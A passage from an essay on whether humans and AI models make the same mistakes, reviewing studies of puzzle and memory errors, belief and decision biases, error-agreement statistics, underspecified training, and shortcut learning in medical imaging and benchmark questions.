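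Rules that fit only some of the examples account for about a fifth of the human errors that the search could reproduce, and for 15% to 34% of the models'. Most of the other reproduced errors came from programs that fit none of the examples. The examples that people's partly correct rules fit were more often the first ones shown (41%) than the last (17%). This suggests that people settle on a rule early and don't check it against all the examples. But puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later complication will still fit the early ones. GPT-OSS-120B's errors showed a similar pattern at all three levels of effort, though at low and medium effort it disappeared on the smaller set of puzzles that every solver got wrong at least once. Qwen3.5-27B's errors hardly showed it.

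**Using the wrong feature** was the most common kind of error for people and for both models. The solver does the right sort of thing but bases it on the wrong property, such as position instead of rarity. A language model sorted the programs by kind of error and put 45% of people's reproduced errors in this group. The models' share ranged from 43% to 64%, but those figures come only from the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made an error, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figure for people.

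People made different mistakes on another puzzle, which required arranging four copies of a grid in a square, each turned 90 degrees further than the last. Some people made four copies without turning them, some used mirror images, and others applied the right rule to only part of the grid.

### The same kind of error on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could tell human errors from model errors. They trained three types of classifier on the differences between each wrong program and the correct one, such as one fewer "rotate" and one more "mirror". They then measured how often each classifier, given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, rated the model's error as more likely to come from a model. Guessing would give 50%.

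| Model setting compared with people | Result across the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium effort | 68% to 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 57% to 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58% to 61% |

The classifiers could reliably identify errors from the settings that were less accurate than people, but were not reliably better than guessing for the two settings that were more accurate than people.

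This is some of the best evidence that people and models make similar mistakes, but it doesn't establish that their errors are the same. All the estimates are above 50%, and with only 56 puzzles a modest difference would be hard to confirm. The classifiers also used only counts of operations, so they couldn't tell apart different wrong grids that had the same counts. In those counts, extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of human errors and in 10% to 16% of each model setting's errors, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

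People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model setting, while the model settings correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four settings are the same model at different levels of effort, which probably accounts for some of the higher correlations. The human success rates are also noisy because participants gave only about 11 wrong answers per puzzle in total, which would somewhat lower the correlation between people and models.

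People and models can therefore make the same kinds of mistakes on different puzzles. A person may colour the rightmost shape in one puzzle because doing so fitted the first two examples, and a model may take a similar shortcut in a different puzzle that the person solves. κ would include no shared error, and misclassification agreement would have no pair of wrong answers to compare. Someone who knew the common error patterns could guess what a model's wrong answer might look like, but would have little idea which puzzles it would get wrong.

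The similarity also covers only the errors the search could reproduce, about half of them. The rest may need more changes to the correct program, or may follow no clear rule. Because the method can't add lines, it probably also misses people and models that made the rule too complicated. If people and models differ most in their stranger mistakes, this comparison would make them look more alike than they are.

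Even for reproduced errors, the explanations are uncertain. LeGris and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 148 artificial errors whose cause they knew, and it identified the right kind of error at most 76% of the time. When it was wrong, the search had usually found a different change that led to the same wrong grid.

### Similar memory scores, different slips

Memory tests show the opposite pattern. People's and models' scores can be brought closer together while their errors remain different. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one of them, the digit span task, participants see increasingly long lists of digits and repeat each one in order. The score is the length of the longest list they repeat perfectly.

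People could repeat 6.9 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 digits, the longest reported, without a mistake. To make the models behave more like human users, the researchers tried to make the models forget. They either told the model to act like a person with a limited memory, or let it keep only four short notes and made it answer from those.

Both methods brought the models' scores closer to people's on this task, though the instruction alone helped only a few of the models. Wang and colleagues then compared the wrong answers. When people repeated a list incorrectly, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, versus 87% for models told to imitate human memory.

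For example, if the list is 5 1 8 3 9 2 7 4, a model imitating a person might answer 5 1 8 3 6 2 7 4, with a single digit changed. People seldom make this mistake. They more often lose or add a digit, which also puts the later digits in the wrong places. This may be why people who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the imitating models. Models with four notes differed from people in the opposite direction. They often gave only the beginning of the list, and after one wrong digit they got the next one wrong 94% of the time.

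In Green's terms, the match in scores is molar, because it doesn't extend to the individual mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five people, including their mistakes. This made its scores more like people's on the same task, but did little to make them more like people's on a different memory task. The examples seem to have helped it copy people's results on a particular task rather than the limits of human memory in general.

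### Belief and logic

People tend to accept an argument with a true conclusion even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, as in "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers." They also tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "All mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk." Psychologists call this well-known error *belief bias*. It is one of several *content effects*, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it.

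In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that models make such errors in arguments like these and in the Wason selection task, where the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later studies that found similar effects with other rules of logic.

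Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry out logical reasoning. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on the subject, but that these are entangled with world knowledge. This may be why a model's answer to a question that is only about logic can depend on whether the conclusion is true.

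By the end of 2025, belief bias had almost disappeared in the best models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when the two conflict. The difference was less than 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which all judged about 99% of the arguments correctly. It was 47 points for the weaker Llama 3.2 3B and 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model.

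The larger figures are misleading, though. Half of the arguments used made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. As a result, the totals they report imply the following mix:

| | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments | Score of a model that always answers "invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and belief agree | 18 | 64 | 78% |
| Logic and belief conflict | 58 | 20 | 26% |

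A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. That alone would produce an apparent bias of about 30 points, slightly more than the 28 that Poddar and colleagues measured. Its errors came from rejecting too many arguments in general, and there is little sign that belief affected them. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether the remaining errors are on the arguments that people get wrong.

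### Intuitive errors and decision biases

People also make mistakes when they answer too quickly. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that earlier GPT models made similar intuitive errors, while ChatGPT made fewer or none.

That history is summarized by Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, who tested whether newer models still have human biases and whether longer reasoning removes them. The study covered seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and six biases that are well known in people. For each bias there were five business decisions in two versions, one neutral and one with a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. Every answer was a point on a scale, so Kraishan could measure how far the detail moved it and in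 which direction:

s = k · (average answer with the detail − average neutral answer) / (number of options − 1).

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive s means the answer moved in the direction a person's would. The only clearly human-like effect was *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards itself. Its average s was 0.16, which would be a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale.

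*Framing* the same outcome as a gain or as a loss changes people's choices. It also changed the models' choices, but in the opposite direction (s = −0.34), and the effect was larger than that of anchoring. Three other biases, including loss aversion, were also reversed on average in all seven models, but each bias was tested with five decisions, so those results could be due to the particular decisions used.

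Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of the biases, but the test was limited. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning however much Kraishan allowed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Asking a model to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but only by about a tenth.

Earlier studies of a wider range of models mostly found biases in the same direction as people's. Kraishan used newer models, fewer decisions and a different scoring method, and can't tell which of these explains the disagreement. If the framing result holds up, these models would pass a test for only the human form of the bias, even though the wording still changes their decisions.

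## What shared mistakes show about shared reasoning

According to step 3 of the argument, a person and a model that miss the same items are using the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues hold that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. They are right that similar errors don't prove a shared strategy, but similar errors aren't necessary either. Two solvers can share a strategy and still make unrelated errors if those errors come from chance rather than from the items.

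### Different strategies, same errors

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two programs that sort a list of numbers. Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind it, then does the same within each group. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. The strategies differ, but both programs always return the same list, so you could not tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

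Two solvers can also make the same mistakes while using different methods. Suppose one recognizes animals by their outlines and the other by their fur, and heavy blur hides both cues. On a test of 70 sharp photographs and 30 heavily blurred ones, both get the sharp ones right and the blurred ones wrong. Their κ is 1, even though they would give different answers for a sharp picture of a cat's outline filled with a clock's texture.

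In a less extreme case, half the photographs are sharp and half are blurred. Each solver gets 95% of the sharp ones and 40% of the blurred ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. κ is then 0 for each half taken separately but 0.34 on the whole test, which is about the same as κ between two people on the cue-conflict images. A κ this high needs a common cause, but here that cause is the blur in the photographs.

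The order of the items can also produce shared errors. People tire and make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment, so if everyone sees the pictures in the same order, their errors will coincide more often than they would by chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

### Same strategy, different errors

Two solvers can use the same strategy and still have a κ of zero, although Geirhos and colleagues also write that a κ of zero implies different strategies. Suppose two clerks add columns of figures by the same method, all the sums are equally hard, and each clerk slips at random on one sum in ten. Both will be right on 81% of the sums and both wrong on 1%. This 82% overlap is the amount expected by chance, so κ is zero. If one clerk did the same sums on two different days, the expected κ between her two sets of answers would also be zero.

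A short calculation shows when the claim does hold. Suppose two solvers use the same procedure, which fails on each item with some probability q, and their slips are independent. If m is the average of q over all the items, the observed overlap exceeds the expected overlap by twice the variance of q, and the largest possible excess is 2m(1 − m). Therefore

κ = variance of q / (m(1 − m)).

Each solver in this table gets 90% of the items right, and both always use the same procedure:

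| How often the procedure fails | κ |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time on every item | 0 |
| 2% on half the items, 18% on the other half | 0.07 |
| 2% on nine-tenths of the items, 82% on the rest | 0.64 |
| Never on nine-tenths of the items, always on the rest | 1 |

A shared strategy guarantees shared errors only if the errors depend on the item rather than on chance. Researchers can check this by giving one solver the same items twice. The κ between the two runs is a reasonable estimate of the κ between that solver and another with the same strategy and rate of slips.

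Random slips are a poor explanation for the low agreement between people and networks in the picture experiments. A standard image classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, and people agreed with each other well above chance, so their errors also depended partly on the picture. Unequal accuracy better explains some of the gap. Slips matter more with language models. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, about half of the models' shortfall came from prompts that a model solved on some attempts but not others, so testing each prompt once would understate how much two models have in common.

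### Matching outputs and matching processes

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The *computational* level is what the system does and why, such as putting numbers in order. The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes, such as those of Quicksort or Mergesort. The *implementational* level is the physical machinery, which could be a computer chip or a person sorting numbered cards.

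A strategy, in the sense of step 3, belongs to the algorithmic level. Brains and chips can share a strategy despite their different machinery, because the same algorithm can run on both.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a similar distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same process to produce it. Shared errors on a test are evidence of weak equivalence, and only for the inputs tested.

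To support strong equivalence, Pylyshyn asked for evidence about the process, such as how the time or effort a system needs changes from one input to another. This evidence is decisive for the sorting programs. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to sort 1,000 numbers, using a simple version of Quicksort that always compares the other numbers in a group with the first.

| List | Quicksort | Mergesort |
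|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 11,000 | 8,700 |
| Already in order | 499,500 | 5,000 |

Another kind of evidence is a system's intermediate results. Halfway through sorting, Mergesort has sorted the first half of the original list and not touched the second. Quicksort has already moved all the smaller numbers to the front. To get this evidence from people, Pylyshyn suggested looking at what they report while they think aloud.

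He also wanted to know which parts of a person's behaviour change with their beliefs and goals. A response that changes when someone learns a new fact probably comes from reasoning with that knowledge. If no belief can change the response, it may come from the fixed structure of the mind, which a model would need to reproduce separately.

### Limits that hide what a solver knows

Some limits affect the same items every time, unlike random slips, but can still have little to do with strategy. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In psychologists' experiments,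 babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

Firestone argues that comparisons of people and machines need similar care, and suggests three ways to make them fairer. One is to give machines human limits. Some changes to a picture are too slight for people to notice but still change a network's answer. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still made them misidentify pictures. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who glimpsed the altered picture also called it a dog.

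Researchers can also test people under the same limits as a machine. Networks label some patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, with high confidence. But they have to choose from a fixed list, which has no option for a pattern that only looks a bit like an object. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, the participants chose the network's label more often than they would have by chance.

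Sometimes a fair test needs different items for each solver. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. On the same patches, networks' accuracy declined gradually as the patches shrank, which suggested that they recognized objects in a fundamentally different way. But the experimenters had selected the patches using people's responses. When Christina Funke's team selected patches using networks' responses instead, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

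These experiments show that an AI system's strange errors are weaker evidence than they seem that it uses a different strategy from people. But the experiments aren't strong evidence of a shared strategy, because a person needs only a rough sense of what the pattern resembles to pick "crossword puzzle" over "bagel".

Researchers also risk attributing every difference to a superficial limit. The best safeguard is to remove the suspected limit and measure what changes. Wolff and colleagues did this by blurring the pictures they gave OpenCLIP, which closed more than half of the gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with each other.

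Some differences remain after such adjustments. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two abstract shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on this task, and all of them performed at or near chance. Human eyesight can't explain why people did better, and neither can the answer choices, which were the same two for people and networks.

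Kim and colleagues suggested that networks without feedback are fundamentally unable to learn such relations well. The failures of nine networks are not enough evidence for that conclusion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and found that feedback might not be necessary.

The same caution applies to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do.

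### Why good predictions are weak evidence

Vision scientists often use a broader version of step 3. If a network predicts people's errors, or the activity of neurons in the visual system, they treat this as evidence that the network works like the visual system. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that this evidence is weak. They borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in entirely different ways.

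Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the kind of object. A network could therefore classify the photographs by the patch alone, and the networks learned this shortcut. The researchers then compared them with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

The comparison used *representational similarity analysis*. For every pair of images, researchers measure how much the network's responses differ and how much the neurons' responses differ. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

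The score depended heavily on where the patches were. When categories that the neurons responded to similarly had patches in similar places, the network scored about as well as one trained on ImageNet and then on photographs without patches. The patch-trained network matched the neurons' overall pattern of similarities even though it classified objects by a few pixels, which monkeys don't do.

Ordinary photographs can cause the same problem, because shape and texture usually go together in them. A network with a texture bias may therefore predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

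The benchmarks are also unstable. Bowers and colleagues describe a network that scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 0.245 on another. It ranked in the top ten on the first and outside the top 110 on the second. At the time, Brain-Score's comparison with IT relied on five studies with a total of three monkeys.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature of the images at a time and check whether people and models respond the same way. They prefer what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severe* tests, which a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant respect.

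Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims about networks were exaggerated, but think the overall verdict on them is too pessimistic. They point out that the known failures reflect networks at one point in time, and that some newer networks prefer shape to texture or handle distortions as well as people do. For many of the psychological effects that networks fail to reproduce, no traditional model that works on actual images succeeds either. They also think a good model must both predict and explain, because an explanation that predicts nothing can't be trusted.

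Another reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), reports that networks' strategies become less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. It recommends changing how networks learn. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists still disagreed in November 2026 about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand the brain.

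Wichmann and colleagues were right that the gap between human and model errors could shrink. By 2026, four models matched people's errors on silhouettes as closely as people match each other's. But this doesn't answer Bowers and colleagues' objection, because a high κ doesn't identify which features a model used. Even on a silhouette, a model might rely on a distinctive ear while a person relies on the whole shape.

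### Predicting the model from the brain

Most comparisons with the brain also test only how well a network predicts neurons, not how well neurons predict the network. Researchers show a network and a monkey the same images and fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's responses. *Forward predictivity* is how well those sums predict the neurons' responses to new images. Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto added the opposite test, *reverse predictivity*, which measures how well the neurons predict each unit's responses.

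A network can predict neurons much better than the neurons predict the network. Suppose half of a network's units respond to shape and the other half to texture, while the recorded neurons respond only to shape. The network could predict every neuron perfectly, because the sum of units fitted to each neuron can ignore the texture units, but the neurons could predict only the shape units. A network that predicts neurons well may therefore still have features the brain doesn't use, and those features may cause errors that people don't make.

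*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) recounts that Kar's group found this asymmetry in real networks, with models predicting neurons much better than neurons predicted models. Part of such a gap could come from recording too few neurons, because information in the brain that the electrodes didn't record can't help predict the network. Kostousov and colleagues used recordings from 168 sites.

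The asymmetry also depends on training. Kostousov and colleagues trained versions of one network with an added penalty that pushed it to concentrate its responses in fewer independent patterns. Reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% of the variation in the network's units. A combined score,

2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse),

rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but these figures imply that it fell to about a third, from at least 45%. So the two directions became more equal partly because the network got worse at predicting the brain.

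Some evidence suggests that the model units whose responses can be predicted from neural activity are also the ones that matter for behaviour. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that the most predictable units were better than the least predictable ones at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. This links similar internal responses to similar behaviour, but only as a correlation.

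### Evidence that could separate strategies

Better evidence comes from tests in which rival strategies would give different answers. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which people and a network had learned to classify figures made of several parts. The network seemed to do as well as people until the experimenters rearranged the same parts so that what had been above was now below. People changed their classification, but the network didn't. It had apparently learned which parts were present and ignored how they were arranged.

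Word order allows a similar test for language. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a solver that relied only on vocabulary would treat them alike. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study suggesting that language models organize the meaning of such sentences differently from people. A model might still answer correctly who bit whom, and then comparing errors wouldn't reveal the difference.

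Researchers can also search for inputs on which two candidate models disagree and see which model people agree with. This is useful when several models all match people on ordinary images, because more images of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses the reasons for provoking such disagreements in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

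Response times are useful for the same reason as in the sorting example. Reasoning models and people tend to spend more effort on the same problems, including additions that require carrying a digit. This match is less likely to arise by accident than a similar score, although many different procedures would need an extra step for carrying.

*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) compared vision networks that lack feedback connections with neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, the networks explained less than 20% of the variation in the neurons' responses, significantly less than at earlier times. This was also when the objects in many difficult images could first be identified from the neurons' responses. The monkeys' brains were apparently still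 processing those images in a way that the networks didn't reproduce.

The most direct evidence comes from changing part of the process and seeing which answers change. Researchers later used a drug to silence part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which sends signals back to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The monkeys got worse specifically at the images that IT normally takes longer to process, and both their neural activity and their behaviour became more like those of networks without feedback. This suggests that feedback accounts for some of the difference between monkeys and those networks. Adding feedback to a network doesn't necessarily close the gap, though, since CORnet-S has feedback and still made almost the same errors as ResNet-50.

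## Why a test set leaves other failures undetermined

Step 4 of the argument is that a person and a model that use the same strategy will also fail on the same new items. To predict shared failures from this, we need to know that their strategies are the same. The evidence for that usually comes from the test set, which can't settle the question because many different rules can give the same answers on any finite set of items.

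For example, a simple rule for leap years is to count every year divisible by four. The full rule leaves out years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. The two rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, because 2000 is a leap year under both. They would get the same score on a test made up of those 199 years, but they give different answers for 1900 and 2100.

### What agreement on 1,000 items guarantees

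Suppose two solvers agree on all 1,000 items in a test, and the items are a random sample of a larger collection. If the solvers disagree on a share d of that collection, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the test is (1 − d)^1000, which is 5% when d is about 0.3%. We can therefore be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of the collection. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test items, so it is 3% for 100 items and 0.03% for 10,000.

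This guarantee covers only items drawn in the same way from the same collection. It does not limit disagreement on other items, such as photographs from a different camera or questions in a different format. A *distribution shift* is this kind of change between the data a system was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives later.

A test set can also miss rare items. If one photograph in 1,000 is upside down, a random test of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none. The solvers could then disagree about every upside-down photograph in the collection without the test revealing it. Failures can also be limited to a narrow set of inputs. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, models often solved three versions of a prompt and failed a fourth that looked nearly identical.

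Perfect agreement on 1,000 items is also far more than any comparison of people and models has found. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, and even its κ with people was only 0.59.

### One hundred runs of the same model

Training data are finite too, so they don't fully determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new items of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models it produces then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial strengths of the network's connections.

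Suppose a model rates how much a picture looks like a cat by calculating

score = a · (catlike shape) + b · (catlike texture).

If shape and texture always go together in the training and test pictures, all values of a and b that add up to 1 give the same scores. A model with a = 1 uses only shape and one with a = 0 uses only texture, but they give different scores only on pictures where shape and texture don't go together, such as the cue-conflict images.

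D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading cue improves the test score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks revealed the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model on that data would use them, and retraining the network would probably produce the same fault. When training is underspecified, repeated runs can instead produce models with different faults.

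The clearest demonstration is an experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started with the same version of BERT and used the same examples, and only the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer varied.

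They then tested each run on sentence pairs that show whether it relies on a shortcut. In the training data, if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would get 50% of these test pairs right.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
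| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Shared words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Shared words, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 66% | 19% |

The runs also made very similar mistakes on the standard test. All 100 runs got the same 526 of its 9,815 items wrong, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items on average. That implies a κ of at least about 0.74, which is higher than any κ between a person and a model in the picture experiments. But one run could fail every sentence with a swapped subject and object while another got two-thirds of them right. So models that agree closely on a test, even on the items they get wrong, won't necessarily fail in similar ways elsewhere.

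The runs disagreed on about 7% of the standard items, but their scores didn't show which runs relied most on the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that compared the strengths of the models' internal connections. The runs that did better on the swapped words and those that relied on the shortcut had settled into separate regions of the possible strengths.

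The experiment is a strong test of step 4 because the runs had so much in common. A person and a model differ in both design and training, so there is even less reason to expect them to treat new items alike. Both studies are old, however, and BERT's particular mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models.

McCoy and colleagues contrast the runs with people, who tend to arrive at similar rules of grammar despite hearing very different sentences as children. This may be why step 4 seems natural. We can often predict how one person will handle a new sentence from how another does, because people are alike in many ways that the test didn't measure. A model can get a similar test score without being like people in those other ways.

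### Detecting the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcuts matter most when a system moves to a new setting. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

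The data made a shortcut almost inevitable. All 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and other online sources, while all 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, such as the style of the markers that label the left and right sides of the body.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They also trained networks on a second dataset, from one region of Spain, and tested each network on both. They report AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset used in training, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other one, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

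Harder cases could also cause such a drop. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while some patients who test positive have lungs that look normal. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

They then edited the X-rays to see what changed the networks' answers:

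- **Swapping the side markers.** When an X-ray without COVID-19 received the marker from one with it, the network's estimated probability of disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The X-ray with COVID-19 still got a probability of about 99% after the swap, so the marker wasn't the only cue.
- **Moving the shoulders.** Patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-19 images. Moving them to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the estimated odds of disease more than 600 times.

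The networks had probably learned something about the disease as well. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the markers and the edges of the image, but it also changed the lungs in ways that fit what radiologists look for. Still, they conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the original networks' performance. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked on both datasets, so even a test at a new hospital can make a system look better than it is.

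An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018), shows how much a network can gain just by identifying the hospital. It combined X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on the combined X-rays, but only 0.805 within one system and 0.733 within the other.

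A radiologist might miss as many cases as one of these networks on the original test, but wouldn't change a diagnosis because the letter "L" appeared in a different typeface. DeGrave considered clinical use of the COVID-19 systems "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast indicated the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had compiled.

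### Answering medical questions without the image

Current models can also get questions right for reasons the test's writers didn't intend. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA that combine a short description of a patient with one or more images, and then removed the images.

| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
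|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| JAMA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% |

On the JAMA questions, the two models scored less than 2 points apart with the images and 8 points apart without them, so models with similar scores depended on the images to different degrees. But high scores without the images don't prove that a model used a shortcut, because a doctor could also answer many of these questions from the description.

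Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without the image, compared with 20% for guessing and 66.3% with the image. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easier to rule out. GPT-5 seems to have used the original combination of options as a clue, perhaps because it had seen these questions in training.

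In another test, researchers changed the image in each of 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but the size of the drop suggests that the model had partly learned to associate particular questions or images with particular answers.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks with the images removed. These figures overstate the problem because guessing also earns points. On a test with four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is 31% of the accuracy of a model that scored 80%. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) subtracts the score expected from guessing. On its questions, 14 models averaged 16 points above guessing with the text alone and about 45 to 55 points above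 it with all the inputs, so text accounted for roughly a third of their advantage over guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its mistakes couldn't depend on what the X-rays looked like, as a radiologist's often do. It would also be useless for reading a new patient's X-ray, despite its better score.

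Equal scores can arise in the same way. On the brain-scan questions in *NeuroQA* (2026), a system given only the text scored 49.4%, and clinicians averaged 48.9%. The clinicians answered only 100 of the questions, and guessing would score 39.5%, so these scores are weak evidence of how good either was. But they illustrate how a system can match clinicians on questions about images without using the images.

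Some of the cues are in the wording of the options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested open models on six sets of medical questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. The researchers then took 306 questions in which the right option was longer or more specific than the others and rewrote the options to remove this cue. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, although the medical content and the right answers stayed the same. Removing two other kinds of cue lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 4.8 points.

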